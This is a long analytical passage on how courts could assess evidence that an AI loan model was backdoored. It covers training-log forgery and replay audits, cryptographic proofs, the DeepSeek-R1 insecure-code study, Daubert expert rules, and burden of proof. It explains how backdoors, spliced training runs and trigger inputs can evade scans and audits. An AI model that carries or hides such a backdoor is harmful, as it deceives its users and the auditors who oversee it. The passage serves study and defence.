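Ordinary training logs, lists of data files and access records can show who was able to change the model and when, and may contain the poisoned examples. However, the trainer produces these records and can leave out a file or write the whole log afterwards. If the trainer gives a third party a digital fingerprint of the records during training, later changes can be detected, but the fingerprint does not show whether the original records were true.

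Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check training records against the model. The trainer provides the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. A model briefly performs better on data it has just been trained on than on other data, so each checkpoint should show this effect most strongly for the examples that the records place just before it. The auditor can also retrain from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Testing for the recent-data effect takes less computing than retraining, about 1.3 per cent of what the original training used.

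The simplest way to forge a training record is to declare the finished weights to be the "random" starting point. A subtler way is to join the beginning of a clean training run to the end of the run that planted the backdoor. Choi and colleagues found that such a join leaves a sudden jump in the weights, after which the model shows no sign of having memorized the earlier data. To prevent trainers from choosing a convenient starting point, their method derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash, a short code computed from the dataset. Changing one character of the data therefore changes the whole order.

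A few secretly added examples are much harder to catch. The auditor can't test whether the model memorized examples the auditor doesn't know about, and retraining will reveal them only if the auditor picks the stretch of training in which they were used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. For the bank, a log that passed these tests would rule out wholly invented training records but not carefully poisoned training data.

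### Repeating the training

Retraining is a limited test for tampering because even an honest repeat normally doesn't give exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. These small differences grow over a long training run. An auditor who gets different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering, and has to allow a margin of difference that could conceal a small alteration.

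In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this excuse by fixing the order of operations, the source of random numbers and the order of the data. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and published all its training data and checkpoints every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same weights to the last bit. No single machine could replay the whole run, so they want many independent auditors to check different steps.

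Exact replay has also worked on larger models for the shorter job of fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched. In a small separate test, its checks rejected four forged records and accepted five genuine ones. This shows the checks work but does not establish a detection rate.

The value of a partial replay depends on how many training steps the trainer falsified. An auditor who replays a random tenth of the steps has an 88 per cent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 20 of them, but only a 10 per cent chance if the trainer falsified one. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes it harder to falsify just a few numbers. After every step, the system adds a signed entry to a chained record, with compact fingerprints of the weights and the data, and it replays some steps at random.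 On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 1.19 times slower. The system can also confirm that a particular file was not used, which a trainer could show to a bank that accuses it of using a known poisoned dataset.

In the practical version, the program that signs the record runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. That may be reasonable among researchers comparing results, but a court would be relying on a safeguard that runs on the suspect's own computer.

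Even a perfect replay proves only that the declared data and procedure produced these weights. If the declared data contained a poisoned example, the replay would still match. Someone still has to examine the data, and even that may miss a backdoor, since Bouaziz and colleagues taught models a secret that appeared nowhere in their training data. Exact replay mainly helps by limiting where someone could hide a backdoor. If a step fails to match, the bank also learns which date and batch of data to ask about.

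### Cryptographic proofs and shared randomness

In principle, a trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure without revealing its data or weights. Such a proof would be very hard to fake, but it currently takes too long to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and language models are far larger.

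Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score, which takes less computation. The trainer first commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint that fits only them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took about two minutes. The bank could be sure that the score was genuine, but a backdoored model also scores well on questions that lack the trigger. A judge who hears of a "zero-knowledge proof of training" should therefore ask exactly what was proved.

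The timing of a test is essential, because a dishonest trainer who knows the test data in advance can prepare a model that passes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models. Most of them either did not state when the auditor reveals the test data or required trust in the trainer's model or data. Specialised hardware can also provide evidence by signing a statement of which program ran on it. *OVIG* (2026) lists this as an alternative to proofs that are still impractical for routine use, but anyone relying on the signed statement must trust the hardware and its maker.

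None of this excludes a backdoor planted through rigged random numbers unless somebody controls those numbers too. If the buyer can neither supply the numbers nor check how the trainer drew them, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate them together. Each party seals a random number, then they all open their numbers at the same time and combine them. The result is random if at least one party is honest. The parties can still cheat if they all collude. A trainer might also accept the numbers and then use others, so the buyer would need a replay of the training or a proof that it started from the agreed numbers.

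*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a simpler rule, that every training run should start from a public random number generator and a short seed. The trainer could then try different seeds but could not shape the starting weights around a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified training suits a buyer who needs only computing power. The bank hired the trainer for its expertise, including in choosing the data and the design, so there may be no agreed procedure to verify.

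### Witnesses and keys

An employee who saw the backdoor being planted can say who did it and why, which no scan shows. The employee may also be mistaken, resentful or hoping for a reward. The account is much stronger if it includes details that others can check, such as the trigger, the name of a data file or the week in which someone changed the weights. Someone inventing a story is unlikely to get several of these right.

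The value of a backdoor key as evidence depends on how hard it would be to find one after training. A fixed trigger phrase in the trainer's files is suspicious, but an honest trainer may have discovered it with a scanner and written it down. The secret list in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues is much stronger evidence, because nobody could feasibly find it once the model was trained.

An accuser could fake either kind of evidence by altering the bank's copy of the model and planting the key in the trainer's files. If both sides kept a fingerprint of the weights taken at delivery, comparing it with the bank's copy would expose the change. If a list fits weights that match the original fingerprint, the bank cannot have added the backdoor after delivery. The court would still need to know how the trainer used the list, since an honest company might keep one to prove it owns the model.

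### Planted or accidental: the DeepSeek-R1 study

A difference in behaviour can be real but unplanned. The best-known example concerns DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, found that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

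Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", none of which had any bearing on the task. They sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model, and had another language model score the code for security flaws. That model was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. The researchers ran the raw weights themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

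Without any such description, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45 per cent of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong.

These differences are modest. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase; the Tibet rate of 27.2 per cent is about 8 percentage points above the 19 per cent baseline. With 250 answers per description, that is about 68 flawed programs instead of about 48. Among 121 descriptions, chance alone could produce a few gaps that large, but it would not explain why they clustered around subjects the Chinese government dislikes. For a customer in Tibet who receives one insecure program, the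 likelihood ratio is only 27.2 divided by 19, or about 1.4.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine why DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code, and that deliberate training to do so seemed unlikely. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that association might have spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

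Earlier figures from the same research fit several explanations. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* cites a Washington Post report that flaws rose from 22.8 per cent for an industrial control system to 42.1 per cent when the customer was the Islamic State. It mentions possible causes including sabotage, a shortage of good training material from some regions, and the model generalising by itself from what it had learned about rebels. Many developers train their models to be wary of terrorists, so the Islamic State result makes it somewhat less likely that a plan aimed at China's domestic critics is the whole explanation.

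An attempt to reproduce the study's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches: CrowdStrike's scoring method on 20 tasks, simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, tests of general programming ability, and 282 examples from a public security benchmark scored by software rather than a language model. None showed a noticeable difference in code quality between the sensitive prompts and the ordinary ones.

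The failure is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 20 tasks and five answers to each, the first test would miss an effect of 8 percentage points more often than it would detect it. It also rated 85 per cent of the ordinary code as vulnerable, against CrowdStrike's 19 per cent, which left little room for an increase. According to the post, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and the team that ran the tests had no security background. A court should treat the effect as plausible but unconfirmed until someone repeats the study with the original tasks and scoring instructions.

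A witness who tested one deployment of a model has not established how another behaves, even if both have the same name. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers of a version hosted by Amazon did not.

Further evidence could help show whether the flaws were planted or are a side effect. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1, and a similar one in Qwen3, which another Chinese company made. It also measured how turning each feature up or down affected political answers. Researchers could run the same test while the model writes code. If the extra flaws disappeared along with the political slant, a side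 effect would be more likely. If they remained, or if DeepSeek's training data turned out to pair the word "Tibet" with insecure programs, the case for planting would be stronger.

A planted behaviour tends to serve somebody's purpose, to appear reliably in response to a narrow trigger and to be absent from models that others trained on similar data. But someone careful might plant a slight effect that looks like an accident, so behaviour alone will rarely establish whether it was intentional.

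### From a working trigger to a bare possibility

Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into levels that separate laboratory demonstrations, suspicious behaviour in released products and confirmed incidents from asserted capabilities or motives. Matsuoka's rule that evidence for each step of a story is not evidence that the whole story happened also applies to a single accused model. For example, proving that backdoors are possible, that the trainer had access and that the bank lost money does not prove that the trainer planted a backdoor.

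The vendor's best evidence is a complete replay that starts from jointly generated random numbers and uses data that the other side has examined. A partial replay is worth less. A clean scan is worth less again, unless the scanner has a measured detection rate on similar models, and the vendor's own assurance is worth very little. For the accuser, the order runs roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

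1. A working trigger together with proof of authorship, such as a key in the trainer's files that fits the weights fingerprinted at delivery, or poisoned examples that a named employee added.
2. A working trigger that has no such effect on comparable clean models. It shows that something is wrong with this model, but leaves open who caused it and whether they meant to.
3. An insider's account, with details that the records or the model confirm.
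4. A training record that fails an exact replay. It shows that the record is false or incomplete, though the trainer may have been hiding something else, such as copyrighted data.
5. A difference in behaviour that independent teams have reproduced, without evidence of intent. CrowdStrike's finding would belong here if someone replicated it.
6. A positive scan that yields no working trigger, which in the bank's example could mean anything from 4 to 47 per cent.
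7. Motive, opportunity and a bad record, which can justify a higher prior and a closer look.
8. The bare possibility of a backdoor, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.

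## When an expert may testify about a hidden backdoor

Most evidence about a backdoor reaches a court through an expert witness. If the other side objects, a US federal judge decides whether the jury may hear the expert. The judge considers whether the expert's opinion rests on enough facts and a reliable method.

### The federal test

For 70 years, most American courts left this question largely to other scientists. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie-detector test because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge could "essentially count heads", according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the same manual for judges as Baker and Hobart's guide. New York and some other states still use a version of the *Frye* standard.

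The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by families who blamed birth defects on the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. Judges now have to assess reliability themselves, and the Court suggested five factors:

- whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
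- whether there are standards that control its use
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

No single factor decides the matter. When the case went back to the appeals court, it again rejected the families' experts. They had done their research for the lawsuit, had not published it and had not explained their method. The court said it had only their qualifications, their conclusions and "their assurances of reliability".

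In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied on studies of infant mice that were injected with massive doses and developed a different cancer, according to the text of the decision on FindLaw. They also cited four studies of people, but two did not link PCBs to lung cancer, one did not mention PCBs and the last involved people exposed to many other possible causes. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, according to the summary in ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*. An expert who uses a scanner's results on small chat models to support an opinion about a much larger model has to close a similar gap.

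*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the reliability requirement to experts who rely on experience instead of science. A tyre expert used his own test, based on four signs, to decide whether misuse had caused a tyre to fail. Some of the signs were present, but he still blamed a defect. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony and said an expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in ordinary professional work.

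Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main points of these cases. Since a 2023 amendment, it has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The amendment was a response to courts that had left juries to weigh weaknesses in the basis for an expert's opinion. It was also meant to stop experts from overstating their conclusions.

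The phrase "more likely than not" applies here to the reliability of the testimony. A judge who thinks there is probably no backdoor may still have to admit testimony from an expert who thinks there is one, and experts on both sides can meet this standard. Appeals courts overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges could reach opposite decisions about the same scanner and both be upheld.

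The English rules put more weight on whether the court needs an expert. A civil court in England and Wales restricts expert evidence to what it reasonably requires, and a party needs permission to use any. For criminal trials, the Law Commission recommended a statutory reliability test in 2011, but Parliament did not enact one. Under practice directions, judges should instead consider factors such as the quality of the expert's data and whether anyone has properly tested the hypothesis behind the opinion.

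### Popper in the Supreme Court

The majority in *Daubert* based its testing factor on Popper. It wrote that scientists generate hypotheses and test them "to see if they can be falsified". Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented from this part of the decision. He did not know what the majority meant by falsifiability and suspected that some judges would not either. He also complained that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

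Susan Haack, a philosopher at the University of Miami, made a more serious criticism in *Trial and Error* (2005) and other work, arguing that the Court had confused being scientific with being reliable. A claim can be falsifiable but false, like the claim that the Earth is flat. Popper was also an odd authority for a test of reliability, because he denied that passing tests makes a theory reliable or even probable. The Court cited him alongside Carl Hempel without noticing that Hempel disagreed with him and thought evidence could confirm a theory.

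A judge who asked only whether an expert's conclusion was falsifiable would favour a witness who says a model has no trigger, without ever having examined it, over one who has found a working trigger. The claim that a model has no trigger is falsifiable because a single trigger would refute it. Because of Popper's asymmetry, the claim that a model has a trigger somewhere is practically impossible to refute, yet an expert may have excellent evidence for it in the form of a working trigger.

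The reply to Haack is that courts need to know whether someone has tested the expert's method and how often it gave the wrong answer, and they don't need Popper's philosophy for that. The list of factors supports this reading because it refers to the "technique or theory" and includes the error rate. *Kumho* supports it too, since the Court said that the standard of reliability comes from the word "knowledge" in the rule, not from the word "scientific". Haack herself thought that in *Joiner* and *Kumho* the Court had quietly moved away from its earlier philosophy.

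This reply is right about scanners, whose error rates are measurable. Falsifiability still has a narrower use, because an expert who can't name any result that would have changed her opinion did not get that opinion from a test.

### Four experts in the bank's case

Suppose the bank has the model's weights and sues the model's trainer, and four experts offer to testify. The first has a working trigger, and the second has a positive scan. The third says only that nobody can rule out a backdoor. The fourth, the trainer's expert, says an audit shows the model is clean. The table applies the *Daubert* factors to each expert's testimony.

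| Factor | Working trigger | Positive scan | "Cannot be excluded" | "The audit shows it is clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Either side can repeat the demonstration | Possible on models with known backdoors | No test result would change the opinion | Possible on models with known backdoors |
| Peer review and publication | Matters little for a repeatable demonstration | Researchers have published several scanners | Published work shows that backdoors are possible in general | Published work reports serious failures by auditors |
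| Error rate | How often the trigger fails, and how often clean models react to it | Mainly the false-positive rate | None, because there is no method | Mainly the share of backdoors that the audit misses |
| Standards | An agreed copy of the model and fixed settings | A threshold set before the scan | None | A written scope and a blind trial on other models |
| Acceptance | Running a program and recording its output is routine | No scanner is a settled standard | Researchers accept the premise for almost any model | Researchers reject the idea that a scan can prove a model clean |

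The expert with the working trigger should have little trouble getting her testimony admitted. When she enters the altered application, the model's refusal becomes an approval, and the trainer's expert can repeat the test on an identical copy. She may go too far if she adds that the trainer planted the behaviour, because models without backdoors have weaknesses too, and courts generally do not let experts testify about what another person intended. If her tests support it, she could say, "This alteration turned a refusal into an approval in 97 of 100 runs. It had no such effect on 20 comparable models that I trained myself, so I think ordinary training is an unlikely explanation." Other witnesses would have to show who planted the behaviour and why.

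The positive scan is the hardest to rule on. Microsoft's researchers developed and published their scanner outside any lawsuit, which courts count in an expert's favour, and they tested it on models they knew to be clean or backdoored. But they tested few clean models, and nearly all the backdoored ones had the same backdoor, so *Joiner* is a serious obstacle if the bank's model is different. A new validation on similar loan models would largely remove that obstacle.

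Even then, the expert must not turn the error rate into a probability that the model has a backdoor. If a scanner flags 1 per cent of clean models, it doesn't follow that a flagged model is 99 per cent likely to have one. The expert could instead say: "The scanner flagged this model. In a blind trial on similar models, it flagged 18 of the 20 with backdoors and none of the 20 without. The court can't tell from the scan alone how likely a backdoor is, because that also depends on the other evidence."

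The bank might want its expert to combine the scan with odd behaviour and gaps in the training records. In *Joiner*, Justice Stevens defended experts who draw a conclusion from many studies together, even if no single study supports it. The majority also considered the studies in combination, and thought the trial judge could find that they weren't enough. An expert who combines evidence should explain how much each item adds and whether the items are independent, so that the judge doesn't have to take her overall conclusion on trust.

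An expert who says that a backdoor "cannot be excluded" is probably correct, but she could say the same of almost any model, and her opinion lacks facts about this one. The National Academies describe a similar weakness in *Stephens v. Union Pacific* (2019), in which a man blamed his mesothelioma on asbestos from his father's work clothes. His experts assumed significant exposure but had no information about how much asbestos his father had been exposed to at work, and the appeals court agreed that their opinions lacked a sufficient basis.

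Courts have started to see the same kind of argument about deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police footage. A US committee has drafted a rule with a similar effect. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a party should not get an inquiry "merely by claiming that it is a deepfake". The party would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item.

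If the trainer relies on its own accuracy tests, this expert can still help by testifying that the model would probably have passed them with or without a backdoor, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether it has a hidden one. An opinion can help a jury without answering the main question. In *United States v. King* (2018), an appeals court allowed a doctor to explain how the defendant's pain clinics differed from ordinary ones, although he could not say that any particular prescription was illegitimate.

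The trainer's expert, by contrast, has a method and facts about this model, but no audit can show that a model is "clean." Security auditors normally list what they examined and what they might have missed, and *Kumho* requires him to do the same in court. The 2023 amendment gives the judge a clear reason to stop him from overstating the result. He could say: "I looked for trigger phrases with a method that found 18 of 20 backdoors planted by an independent team in similar models. I found none here. The method would miss a backdoor protected by cryptography, and I don't know how well it would work against one designed to evade it."

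The bank's expert is wrong to treat the limits of testing as evidence of a backdoor, and the trainer's expert is wrong to ignore them. Once each gives the narrower opinion, they may disagree about very little, and a judge can find this out before trial. English judges can order experts to meet and write down what they agree on. In his *Joiner* opinion, Justice Breyer recommended that American judges use pretrial conferences to narrow the scientific issues and hearings to question the experts. At such a hearing, the judge could ask both experts which backdoors the audit would probably have found.

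### Whether a theorem is admissible

A proof that undetectable backdoors exist fits the *Daubert* factors awkwardly because mathematicians check a proof instead of measuring its error rate. The proof may depend on an unproved assumption, for example that certain lattice problems are hard. General acceptance is a useful guide to that assumption because cryptographers have tried for decades to solve such problems. A judge should rarely have difficulty accepting the theorem itself.

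The expert's testimony is more likely to fail when it applies the theorem to the case. Rule 702 requires a reliable application to the facts, so the expert has to show that the disputed model meets the theorem's conditions. An expert who applies the random-features theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues to an ordinary deep network has the same problem as the experts in Joiner, who relied on mouse studies to link PCBs to the plaintiff's cancer.

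The expert also needs a proper purpose for citing the theorem. The expert can use it to help explain why a search found nothing, or to rebut another expert's claim that a search would have found any backdoor. If the contract or statute makes the issue whether a model could contain a backdoor, the expert can use the theorem to answer that too, but not to show that the trainer planted one.

A judge can exclude even relevant evidence if the risk that it will mislead or confuse the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), which Furman cites when discussing deepfakes, the defence wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the demonstration because nobody had tried to connect it to the messages in the case.

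A theorem, or a live demonstration in which an expert plants a backdoor in another model, could mislead a jury. Jurors might be impressed by how well someone can hide a backdoor and forget that they have heard no evidence about this trainer. But if the bank has already produced altered applications from the profile-cleaning service, the theorem is clearly relevant because it explains how those applications could have worked and why the bank's inspection did not find the cause. The judge can admit it for that purpose and tell the jury not to use it as proof that the backdoor exists.

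### The Toyota cases

The nearest precedent for an unreproducible software fault comes from lawsuits by drivers who said their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. The accelerator pedal in these cars sent a signal to a computer, which opened the throttle. NASA engineers examined the system for the US road safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause for the accidents. They added that this did not prove the electronics could not cause an accident.

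Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the drivers, gave them a specific account of how the software could fail, which NASA's published findings had not done. He and his colleagues spent more than a year studying Toyota's source code under strict secrecy. Barr concluded that an error in the computer's memory, even one flipped bit, could stop a software task that controlled the throttle. The same task ran some of the safety checks, so the checks might not correct a throttle that stayed open. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in a test car, the throttle could stay open.

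In *In re Toyota* (2013), Judge James Selna of the federal court for central California considered a suit claiming that a defect made a 2005 Camry accelerate and crash while Ida St. John was driving it in Georgia. The plaintiff's experts could not identify the exact software error in her car or reproduce the acceleration under normal driving conditions. There was also no physical trace to find, because restarting the car clears the computer's memory. Toyota argued that this left only speculation. Selna nevertheless allowed the software testimony and the design claim to go to a jury, which could infer a defect from the flaws in the code, the driver's account and the evidence against other causes.

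That case did not reach a verdict, but a jury in Oklahoma heard similar evidence the same month in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed after leaving a highway, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr testified that the failure of the software task was more likely than not the cause. Toyota replied that Bookout had probably pressed the wrong pedal, and that nobody had shown this failure in a real car without an engineer forcing it. Her lawyers pointed to a skid mark about 150 feet long as evidence that she had been trying to stop. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

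Toyota's objection has some merit, because forcing a task to stop shows what would happen next but not how often tasks stop by themselves. If they do so extremely rarely, driver error could still be the better explanation, even if the software is badly designed. The experts answered that an accident had happened that needed explaining, and that they had both a mechanism and evidence against the alternatives. The tyre expert in *Kumho* also reasoned by eliminating other causes, but he had discounted signs of misuse that were on his own list and could point to no comparable mechanism.

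The bank could use the Toyota rulings to argue that an expert need not reproduce the exact event. If its expert finds a signature check in the weights and the bank has unexplained approvals, a court might let her testify without producing an input that triggers the backdoor, especially since the proof implies that she could not make one. The rulings do not help an expert who has found no mechanism and has no suspicious event to explain. They also concerned defects, so the drivers did not have to prove that anyone at Toyota had planted the fault.

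A missing trace is also harder to excuse in an AI model. Restarting a Camry destroys the evidence of a memory error, but a backdoor stays in the weights. If the bank kept the suspicious application and an exact copy of the model, it can run the application through the model again. A judge should ask what happened when the bank tried this, or why it did not keep the records. If the trainer ran the model on its own servers and replaced it after the complaint, the bank has a better excuse for the missing trace.

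Selna's ruling also predates the 2023 amendment, and the National Academies advise caution with earlier cases because some courts had been applying the rule too loosely. The Toyota experts might still be allowed to testify today, but the judge would first have to find it more likely than not that they had enough facts and had applied their method reliably. The judge could not leave those questions to the jury.

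### Scanner results without an expert

Suppose the bank has no expert, only a technician who ran a scanner and printed a page reading "backdoor detected". Rule 702 would apply to the opinion of a qualified expert who relied on that page, but it does not clearly apply to a technician who offers no opinion and knows nothing about how the scanner works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a more extreme example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

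Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. Under the revised draft that Furman presents, the party would ordinarily still have to bring an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the system works in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce the result.

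The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The definition does not require a system to learn, so a scanner that classifies a model as backdoored probably fits, even if its maker could argue that it only calculates fixed statistics. An AI agent that investigates a model and reports that the model is clean would fit more easily, and nobody can cross-examine the agent about what it missed.

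The rule would probably not apply to a demonstration of a working trigger, even though the demonstration also produces AI output. When the loan model answers "approve", the bank offers that answer as an example of what the model does, not as a correct judgement about the applicant, much as it might show a jury a faulty lock opening. The bank would still have to prove that this was the same model and that nobody had changed it.

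The rule probably won't be adopted soon. Public comments closed in February 2026, and the Justice Department argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Williams (2026), in *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, supports a rule but wants it to require disclosure of how a party used AI and detailed records of that use. These records would matter with a scanner because a party could run it under many settings and present only the result that helps its case.

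The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule and to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule was by then more than three years from taking effect in any form. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

In the meantime, a court might admit the technician's page under Rule 901, which requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. This is a poor test for a scanner because it can confirm that the page came from the program and requires some evidence that the program produces accurate results, but does not require the judge to find the result reliable. The trainer's best response is to object that the page is an expert opinion offered without an expert.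 A judge who agrees can require the bank to call someone who knows how often the scanner wrongly flags clean models.

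## Who has to prove what, and with whose documents

A judge may admit expert testimony from both sides and still not learn whether the bank's classifier has a backdoor. If one scanner flags the model, another passes it, and nobody finds a trigger, the party with the burden of persuasion loses. In most civil suits that is the accuser, here the bank. There is a serious argument that the trainer should bear this burden instead, because it made the model and kept the records.

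### The argument on each side

Nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor of any kind, but narrower negatives are often provable. The trainer can try every amount for a refused applicant, or use reliable access records to show that nobody changed the weights in a given week. People who want to leave the burden on the accuser usually say that nobody can prove a negative, but proving the positive can also be very hard. If the trainer used the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the bank's expert could find the signature check in the weights and still be unable to produce a trigger. The difficulty of proving a negative is a good reason not to make the trainer rule out every backdoor, but it shouldn't excuse the trainer from answering a specific claim.

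They also say that accusations are easy to make. A competitor can suggest in one sentence that a model might be compromised, and the trainer might spend months on a reply that can't fully succeed. If suspicion were enough to win, every rival and every disappointed customer would have a reason to make an accusation. This argument works well against vague accusations but less well against an accuser who names a trigger, a date or a data file, because a specific claim takes effort to make and could be publicly disproved.

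The argument for shifting the burden of proof to a model's trainer is that the trainer holds the weights, logs and training data. How far this is true depends on what the buyer received. A bank that can only query the model on the trainer's servers has almost none of this evidence. A bank that received the weights has the model itself and all the loan applications, including any altered to trigger a backdoor, which the trainer may never have seen. A data supplier, or the cloud company whose machines were used for training, may hold other evidence. A trainer who unknowingly used poisoned data may hold all the records and still not know whether the model has a backdoor.

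Even if the maker holds all the evidence, that only justifies requiring the maker to disclose it. Disclosure can correct the imbalance without deciding who loses if the documents are inconclusive. A better argument for shifting the burden of proof in some way is that a maker who can win by having no records has a reason not to keep any, and the bank can't fix that afterwards.

### Error costs as a threshold

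One way to choose a standard of proof is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the cost of a wrong finding against the maker, and *B* the cost of wrongly clearing it. A finding against the maker is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. The expected cost of clearing the maker is *p* × *B*. The finding is the cheaper choice when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as:

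*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If a wrong finding of a backdoor is as bad as a wrong clearance, the threshold is 50 per cent, the ordinary civil standard. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 per cent.

Suppose wrongly finding a backdoor would cost the trainer $6 million in damages and lost customers, and wrongly clearing the trainer would cost the bank $4 million in bad loans. The bank should then win only if the probability of a backdoor is above 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. Suppose also that a scanner that flags 1 per cent of clean models gives a positive result. If the bank starts from a 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor, that result raises the probability to 47 per cent, and the trainer wins. If it starts from 1 in 10, the probability rises to 91 per cent, and the bank wins.

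Now suppose the bank says that the backdoor could destroy it, a loss of $10 billion. The threshold drops to 6/10,006, or about 1 in 1,700, so the bank would win even after a clean scan that left the estimate at 1 in 800. At that estimate, any claimed loss above about $4.8 billion is enough. Because the threshold falls towards zero as the claimed loss grows, the bank could win at any estimate above zero by claiming a large enough loss, and the evidence would stop mattering. The trainer could likewise raise the threshold by claiming that a finding would ruin a whole industry.

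A court can limit this by requiring proof of the stakes, as it does for any other damages, and by counting only the losses that its decision would prevent. If the bank would replace the classifier with another vendor's model that is just as likely to have a backdoor, a finding against this trainer would not reduce the future risk. Courts also fix the standard of proof by type of case. This ignores real differences in stakes between civil suits, but it stops anyone from lowering the standard by describing a worse disaster.

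The formula also suggests that moving the burden of persuasion might change less than people expect. If the estimated probability of a backdoor is 1 in 100, the trainer wins whether the burden is on the bank or the trainer, because a backdoor is less likely than not. But courts want evidence about the particular model, and nobody has reliable statistics on how rare backdoors are. A trainer who had the burden could well lose without evidence about this model, and would always lose if required to rule out a backdoor with certainty.

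### A feared manipulation in Arizona

American federal courts can dismiss a claim of hidden tampering before anyone has to prove anything. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lake v. Fontes* (2023), Kari Lake and Mark Finchem, the 2022 Republican nominees for Arizona governor and secretary of state, challenged the state's vote-counting machines. They argued that hackers could manipulate the results despite the state's safeguards. They lost their elections during the case, and by the appeal they wanted the machines banned from future elections.

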